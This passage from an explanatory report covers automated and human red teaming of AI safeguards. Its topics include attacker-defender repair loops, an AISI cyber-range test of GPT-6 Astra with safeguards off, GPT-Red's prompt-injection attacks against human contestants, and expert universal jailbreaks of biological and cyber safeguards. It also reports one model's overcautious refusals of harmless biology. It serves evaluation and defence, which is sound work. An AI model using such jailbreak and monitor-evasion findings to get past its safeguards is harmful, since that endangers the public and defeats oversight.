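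All of these tests concern whether a model helps an attacker. A different kind of loop uses models to repair a computer system so that attacks from any source fail. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. One AI agent looks for weaknesses in the system, another repairs them, and the next round starts with the repaired system. The loop improves the system without training either agent.

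Huang and colleagues tested the method on ten known flaws in one web application for managing a pharmacy. The defender had dealt with 80% of the flaws by the third round and 90% by the fifth. Over the same rounds, the number of successful attacks rose from five to seven, so the defender's improvement was not merely the result of a weakening attacker.

Huang and colleagues also measured whether the repairs broke the application, since a repair that shuts down the service stops every attack on it. The repairs in the attacker-and-defender loop never disrupted the service. In a comparison system whose agents cooperated instead of competing, the disruption rate reached 60%. Huang and colleagues credit the attacker's detailed reports, which let the defender make precise repairs.

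This result is promising, but the test was very small. The 90 percent figure represents nine of ten flaws, all in one application, whereas a large company's network has many applications that depend on one another.

The same paper's second experiment is closer to the other loops described here. The defender improved the rules of a guardrail, a filter around a model, to block jailbreaks, and reached a success rate of 45% with almost no false alarms. This figure isn't comparable to the 90%, which measures how well the agents repaired an application and provides no evidence about whether a model would refuse a criminal's request.

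System repair has one advantage over refusal training, which protects potential victims only from people who use the trained model. A repaired system is also safer from attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

### A capability test with the safeguards off

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. In April, the most advanced result on the institute's ranges had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

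GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The model's true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards to run this capability test. The result therefore cannot show how often Astra would refuse such a task, how often a classifier would block it, or how soon OpenAI would notice the account. The 12 successes were not jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to get past a safeguard. To learn how well the safeguards work, testers would need to repeat the test on the same network with the safeguards on and compare the results.

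The test also made the attack easier in two ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first of these may matter a great deal. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside security company compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of short challenges:

| Challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
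| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

If evasion here means avoiding detection, as it generally does, a network without active defenders doesn't test the one skill in which Astra had barely improved. Irregular also observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy is strong evidence that Astra can find its way through a reasonably secure network, but weaker evidence that it could do so against active defenders.

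The result still matters for safeguards because it shows what a successful jailbreak could unlock. A refusal rate of 91.5% is more worrying for a model that can break into a company's network than for one that can only describe how networks work. Organizations also cannot assume that every such model will have good safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience now.

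### Long tasks split across conversations

A real attack can take far longer than one conversation. Oathout and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organizations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points.

Scale scores each conversation as a whole to account for attackers who split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so three partial replies that together make a working tool are scored as a working tool. This works only if the pieces are in the same conversation.

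OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. For high-risk users, its monitoring systems now consider more context. An automated loop could in principle do something similar by simulating a user's activity over weeks, but the judge would then have to decide when a set of permitted requests becomes forbidden as a whole, which a program that checks for a flag cannot do.

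### Changing tools and targets

Cyber tests become outdated quickly. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber benchmarks because its models had nearly mastered them, and Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Oathout and colleagues report that success on the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later.

The tools change as well. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra could use the web and direct up to 64 other agents at once. A jailbreak test made of written prompts does not show whether a model would refuse to delegate part of a harmful task, or notice when another agent has given it part of one. Targets also change whenever a company updates its software, so an attack that fails in a test may succeed against a later version.

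Even the 91.5% is for a model that OpenAI has since replaced as its top model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety document for the November models, reports OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their jailbreak resistance got worse. The statement covers high-risk requests in general, so the decline may not have been in cyber. But jailbreak resistance clearly does not always improve from one release to the next, so a developer has to run the loop again for each release.

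### Controls on accounts

A test of the model alone cannot show what happens to an account after a suspicious request. At OpenAI, repeated attempts to combine exploits or search for flaws on a large scale can lead to closer automated review and sometimes human review. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, suggest that its owner apply for trusted access, or ban it. Astra's stricter setting for higher-risk accounts refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defense.

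Approved defenders, by contrast, can get more than standard access, though individual members of Daybreak Blue must turn on additional account security to receive it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November 2026, adds a separate model that researchers can use through the Daybreak program to find and confirm exploitable flaws.

A test that omits these controls can underestimate the system's safety if a ban would have stopped the attacker, or overestimate it if the attacker has a defender's account and needs no jailbreak.

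OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and acknowledges it may flag some valuable defensive work. Its safety document for Astra describes how these controls work but does not give the share of malicious accounts they catch or the share of defenders they wrongly restrict. Measuring either share would require realistic account histories from both groups.

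## What human red teamers still contribute

The strongest evidence that automated attackers can replace people is GPT-Red's lead over human contestants in prompt injection, 84% to 13%. Tests of biological and cyber safeguards favor people more. Experts have kept finding serious failures in these safeguards, sometimes within hours, even in a model that OpenAI had also tested with a very large automated search.

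### GPT-Red against human contestants

The scenarios came from the 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Its organizers had already chosen each agent's task and the harm the attacker had to cause. Wallace and colleagues removed the contestant's attack from each scenario and had GPT-Red write a new one. GPT-Red did only part of a red teamer's job, because people had already worked out what an attacker might want from such an agent.

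Practice on the defender explains part of GPT-Red's lead, but the 84% and the 13% may also measure different things. In OpenAI's post, Wallace and colleagues describe both as shares of scenarios, while their paper compares average attack success rates. If 13% is the average for a single human attack, a contestant who made 13 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 84% of the time (1 − 0.87^13 ≈ 0.84). Real attempts are not independent, so this does not estimate what the contestants could have done. But GPT-Red submitted an attack only after practicing, which makes its success rate hard to compare with an average across human attacks.

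OpenAI also ran GPT-Red in an internal copy of the competition. Wallace and colleagues note that success rates in a later test on such a copy were higher than real attackers would get, because the copy leaves out the protections around a finished product. So the 84% may show how GPT-Red compares with people, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to ordinary users.

Even so, GPT-Red's lead is large. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, while a few of GPT-Red's new attacks still worked. A developer who needs many strong attacks on known scenarios would do better to use GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still find kinds of attack it misses. To test that, OpenAI would have to let people and GPT-Red choose their own scenarios, then count the new kinds of failure each found.

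### What experts found in high-stakes safeguards

Several groups of experts have tested OpenAI's biological and cyber safeguards before release. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which attacks companies' safeguards with their cooperation. The published results include:

| System and area | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology | 16 people with relevant doctorates | One campaign | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
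| ChatGPT agent, biology | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| ChatGPT agent and an earlier system, biology | AISI | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | AISI | Six hours to develop the attack | One universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | AISI | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often taking hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web and operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), 16 biology-trained testers, all with earlier experience in biosafety red teaming, made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and flagged 69 others that seemed safe but worth a second look. For each of the 16 submissions above its thresholds, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed.

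Even if all 16 came from the 110 that the testers considered unsafe, about 85% of those 110 still fell below OpenAI's thresholds. The testers may have been cautious, or the thresholds may have been too high. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries sometimes conflict with expert assessments, partly because there is no full consensus on what to restrict.

The testers' prompts also helped measure the model's refusals. Without its other safeguards, the model responded unsafely to 12.1% of a set of challenging prompts from the campaign, compared with 3.1% of difficult prompts that resembled real users' requests. A developer who had used only the second set would have underestimated the failure rate against experts by a factor of about four.

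Human red teamers can also test account controls, which an automated loop that restarts with each conversation cannot do. OpenAI ran two days of the testers' activity through its enforcement system. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but the testers had little reason to hide their worst conversations because their job was to submit them.

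AISI's results on cyber safeguards were less encouraging. Its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from checking whether the final setup stopped this jailbreak, the most serious it had found. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external cyber campaigns, which is good evidence about those attacks but doesn't confirm that it stops AISI's.

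GPT-5.6 allows a closer comparison between experts and automation. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its 700,000-hour automated search and measured it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, initial safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

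The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, and the improved safeguards stopped it completely. But AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch, and these also seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. A developer who looked only at the blocked jailbreak might have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

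An outsider would probably need much longer than AISI did. AISI could read the safety monitor's private reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. The few hours also don't include its testers' prior experience. It is unclear how much of the success was due to human skill, because OpenAI has not published a comparison between AISI and an automated attacker with the same access and time.

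Defenders have done better in biology than in cyber. In the GPT-5.5 tests, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but a classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult examples that subject experts had helped validate. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases, so its miss rate was nearly four times as high in cyber. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the result is consistent with AISI's repeated success in cyber.

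### A 40-fold rise in effort

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures the strength of safeguards by how long experts need to break them. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts took about 10 minutes to find a working universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, which AISI reports as about 40 times as long.

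The two times differ because a publicly known weakness was enough against the first system, while the experts had to develop a new attack against the second. The second system's safeguards had blocked the easier method, which is an improvement because most would-be attackers are not experts and would take much longer to develop their own attack.

But the figure of 40 is imprecise. It comes from one pair of systems, and if the first jailbreak had taken 20 minutes, the ratio would have been about 21. AISI does not name the systems, so the rise may partly reflect a difference between two companies. The jailbreaks were for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in some other areas and systems. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems.

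AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether a novice could use the answer, so the time needed to find a jailbreak measures the strength of a safeguard, not the risk of an attack.

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard is a useful addition to the success rates that automated loops produce, because a safeguard that blocks 99.9% of automated attacks may still take an expert only an afternoon to defeat. But this time also depends on the testers' skill, which can grow as they move from one system to the next. If AISI's team became more skilled between the two tests, the 40-fold rise in expert time would understate how much the safeguards had improved.

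### Bug bounties

OpenAI has used a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, to find jailbreaks related to biological risk. For ChatGPT agent, researchers joined by invitation or application and tried to complete a "ladder" of several steps with one jailbreak strategy. The ladder tests whether a strategy is universal, because one that works for only a single step fails. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI ran a bounty on the same terms for that later model.

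The bounty for ChatGPT agent continued after release, when people were using the finished product with its full protections. It brought in people OpenAI might not have thought to hire. OpenAI paired the bounty with a response team that also watched social media and real traffic for new jailbreaks, confirmed that they worked, and fixed them.

OpenAI has good reasons to control who tries to extract dangerous biological information from its models, but with this selection process, an outsider with an unusual idea may never apply or be accepted. The focus on universal jailbreaks also gives researchers less reason to report narrow failures, even ones OpenAI could learn from. A bounty with no successful claims would therefore be weak evidence of safety unless OpenAI also published how many people took part and how long they tried.

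### The argument for human testers

The case for keeping people in red teaming has three premises:

1. An automated loop searches only the goals, settings and judgments that it is given.
2. Some important harms lie outside them.
3. People can supply what is missing.

If all three are true, a developer who relies only on a loop will miss important harms that people could have found.

The first premise is true of the main published loops, including GPT-Red's. But models now help choose goals too, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did for *ClearHarm*. Developers could add a model that proposes new threats every week, and the loop would then search a much wider range of threats.

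Someone would still need to check the proposals. The *ClearHarm* list, for example, leaves out radiological weapons. An expert working from the usual CBRN list would notice the gap, although several tests designed by people have the same gap. This suggests that a loop needs a second source of goals, and that people are currently the best-tested one.

OpenAI's work on ChatGPT agent supports the second premise. OpenAI's risk threshold concerned help for novices who wanted to create a known biological threat. While working out how the model might cause harm, outside experts also became concerned that it might directly help people who were already experts, and OpenAI addressed this before launch. If an automated loop had taken its goals only from the original threshold, those goals would not have included testing for this risk.

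OpenAI can now include the experts' scenario in its automated tests, so this gap may no longer exist. Each human discovery also makes the next one less likely, and nobody knows how many important harms remain. These are reasonable grounds for doubting how much human testers can add for familiar products, but they are weaker when a model gains a new ability. Ahmad and colleagues recommend outside testers for this situation, when nobody has enough experience with a system to know what a good benchmark would measure.

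AISI's cyber jailbreaks, by contrast, do little to support the second premise, because OpenAI's automated search already targeted cyber misuse. The search missed those particular attacks, which shows that experts could still search better than it did within the same goals, but this advantage could disappear as attacker models improve.

Most of the practical objections concern the third premise. Experts are few and expensive, and Wallace and colleagues say that the time needed to design and run human exercises limits how quickly OpenAI can find new failures. For ChatGPT agent, two virologists from SecureBio spent about 10 hours testing the model, and seven other specialists spent three to five hours each. The nine testers spent about 45 hours in total at most, and a developer cannot simply hire 100 times as many. The work also exposes testers to harmful material, and those who succeed may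 learn something dangerous or leave with a working jailbreak.

Human red teamers may also search as narrowly as an automated loop does. OpenAI told the 16 biology-trained testers to score as high as they could on a rubric based on its own threat scenarios, and it supplied the requests that AISI used in its biology tests. These testers brought their own attacks, but OpenAI had largely chosen their goals. An exercise like this can show that a safeguard fails, but it gives experts little opportunity to point out that the company is focused on the wrong threats.

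The third premise is therefore true only if developers leave testers some freedom. The ChatGPT agent campaign gave testers a degree of freedom by letting them also flag conversations they considered safe. In 25 of these, the model had been too cautious with harmless biology. Reporting them would not have raised the score of an attacker model rewarded only for unsafe answers.

### Four jobs, and how far automation has taken over each

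**Finding new classes of attack** is the job that developers are automating fastest. An early version of GPT-Red found a new family of prompt injections, although Wallace and colleagues note that outside researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. Human testers should do this job only where they find failures that automated attackers miss. The GPT-5.6 results suggest that they still found such failures in cyber misuse in mid-2026.

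Judging specialist answers is partly automated. For one set of biology questions, OpenAI had a model grade the answers, compared its grades with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, and adjusted the rubric. OpenAI also needed trusted labels to measure the accuracy of ChatGPT agent's safety monitor, so it had biology experts label difficult examples. The monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

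Experts may find it harder to check answers as models improve. AISI reported in 2025 that, on open-ended biology questions, leading models scored up to 60% above its baseline for people with relevant doctorates. An expert can still check an answer by consulting colleagues or running a harmless experiment, but that takes much longer than reading it. Automation may therefore reduce the number of answers experts review while increasing the time they spend on each.

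Defining the threat involves both skill and responsibility. OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology to identify the steps where an attacker would most need help and a model could provide it. The company turned their work into a classification of biological content that guided the model's training, the monitors, account enforcement and red teaming. A mistake in that classification could weaken all of these defenses at once, even if OpenAI trains them separately.

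Specialists also help decide what a model should allow. For GPT-5.5, a group of cybersecurity advisers told OpenAI that many kinds of authorized research should remain available when people work on their own systems, open-source software or lab environments. They thought some advanced work was too sensitive for the public but important for verified defenders.

A model could draft much of this and might notice threats that people overlooked. But someone has to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on GPT-5.5 and concluded that its cyber safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. If that judgment is wrong, the public can demand an explanation from the company and its leaders, but a model cannot take responsibility in the same way.

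**Independent assurance** depends least on whether the attacker is a person. A developer benefits from finding its product safe enough to release, so outsiders have reason to distrust its tests, however good its attacker model is. An independent institute could provide assurance that the developer cannot, even with an automated attacker, but it needs to control its tests, have enough access to run them, and be free to publish results the developer dislikes.

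Outsiders can also compare models from different companies, which a developer cannot do by testing only its own. AISI had tested more than 30 leading systems by late 2025 and found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In one comparison based on attacks from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

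Outside testing is currently only partly independent. AISI's work with OpenAI is voluntary, OpenAI supplied some of the requests, and the results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 described here come from OpenAI's own safety documents. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such unfavorable findings, but an outside tester who relies on a developer for access may hesitate to criticize that developer. Mowshowitz suggests that all the leading companies run every test that any of them uses, which would at least make it harder for a company to choose only the tests its model passes.

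### How developers combine people and automation

OpenAI says that it uses manual, automated and mixed red teaming. Its accounts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra show how people and programs can take turns:

1. Experts help define the harms and write rubrics for them.
2. People and automated attackers look for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, four private companies did this for more than a month with a mixture of both methods.
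3. Testers check whether a jailbreak works on several different requests.
4. OpenAI runs the most promising ones on long cybersecurity benchmarks to see how much a model under attack can accomplish.
5. OpenAI changes the safeguards, and the testers try again.
6. Before a later release, OpenAI checks that old jailbreaks have not started working again.

OpenAI followed the last step for Astra. This step makes good use of scarce experts, because a person has to find a jailbreak only once and programs can then test it on every later model. Ahmad and colleagues describe a similar process for less definite findings, in which experts' observations lead to new measurements that a program can repeat.

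People can also direct an automated attacker while it works. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to examples and general guidance about strategy. An expert with a promising idea could therefore have GPT-Red explore many versions of it. Anthropic divided the work similarly in its 2024 red teaming and its nuclear classifier.

Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team uses an open-source tool, PyRIT, to run and score many attacks, but relies on people for specialist knowledge, cultural understanding and judgments about how a response would affect someone in distress. The last two matter less for CBRN misuse than for an ordinary chatbot. In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

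Government institutes increasingly test throughout the year instead of only before a launch. AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and the work has included ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes the collaboration as ongoing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also received early access to ChatGPT agent's safeguards. Continuous testing suits products whose classifiers and policies change between releases, and it lets testers return to problems they have already studied.

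### What the EU's code of practice asks of testers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns some of these habits into commitments. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four main risks: CBRN misuse, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

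Companies that sign the code agree to test their models with up-to-date methods, which can include red teaming, and to do some open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. The open-ended testing addresses the main weakness of a loop with fixed goals. The code does not require human attackers, so a company could use a system like GPT-Red for much of the work.

The code's requirements for people apply to the teams that run the tests. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which members might show through a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work. It should also have enough computing power, information and access to the model, including versions with few or no safeguards where appropriate. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. The private companies that tested GPT-5.6 had about that long, at more than a month. FAR.AI's work on ChatGPT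 agent, done before the code was published, lasted two weeks.

Companies should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two main exceptions. A company can go without them if its model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and publicly for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account. Because some areas of CBRN risk have so few specialists, companies may need the second exception most where outside testing would be most valuable.
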